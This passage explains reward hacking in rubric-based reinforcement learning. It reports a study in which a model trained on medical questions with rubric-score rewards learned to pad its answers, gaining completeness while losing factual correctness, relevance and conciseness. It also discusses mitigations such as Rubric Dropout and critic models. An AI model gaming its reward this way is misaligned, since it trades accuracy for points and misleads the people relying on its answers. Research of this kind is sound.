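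Checklists also reward adding material more readily than leaving it out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using rubric scores as the reward. Three leading models compared its answers with those it gave before training. They chose the new answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubrics, but chose the old answers on 78.4% when they weren't.

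On a seven-point scale, the new answers gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubric points rewarded including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the figures were 76% and 23%. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The judges were models, so people might not dislike the longer answers as much.

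*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to earn points with a formula such as opening every answer with a tidy summary. But this can't add a requirement that was missing from the rubric. A critic reads the finished answer, so it can object to a false statement or a rambling paragraph even if no rubric mentions either. The rater can check whether the statement is false, but whether the paragraph rambles or gives welcome detail depends partly on the reader.
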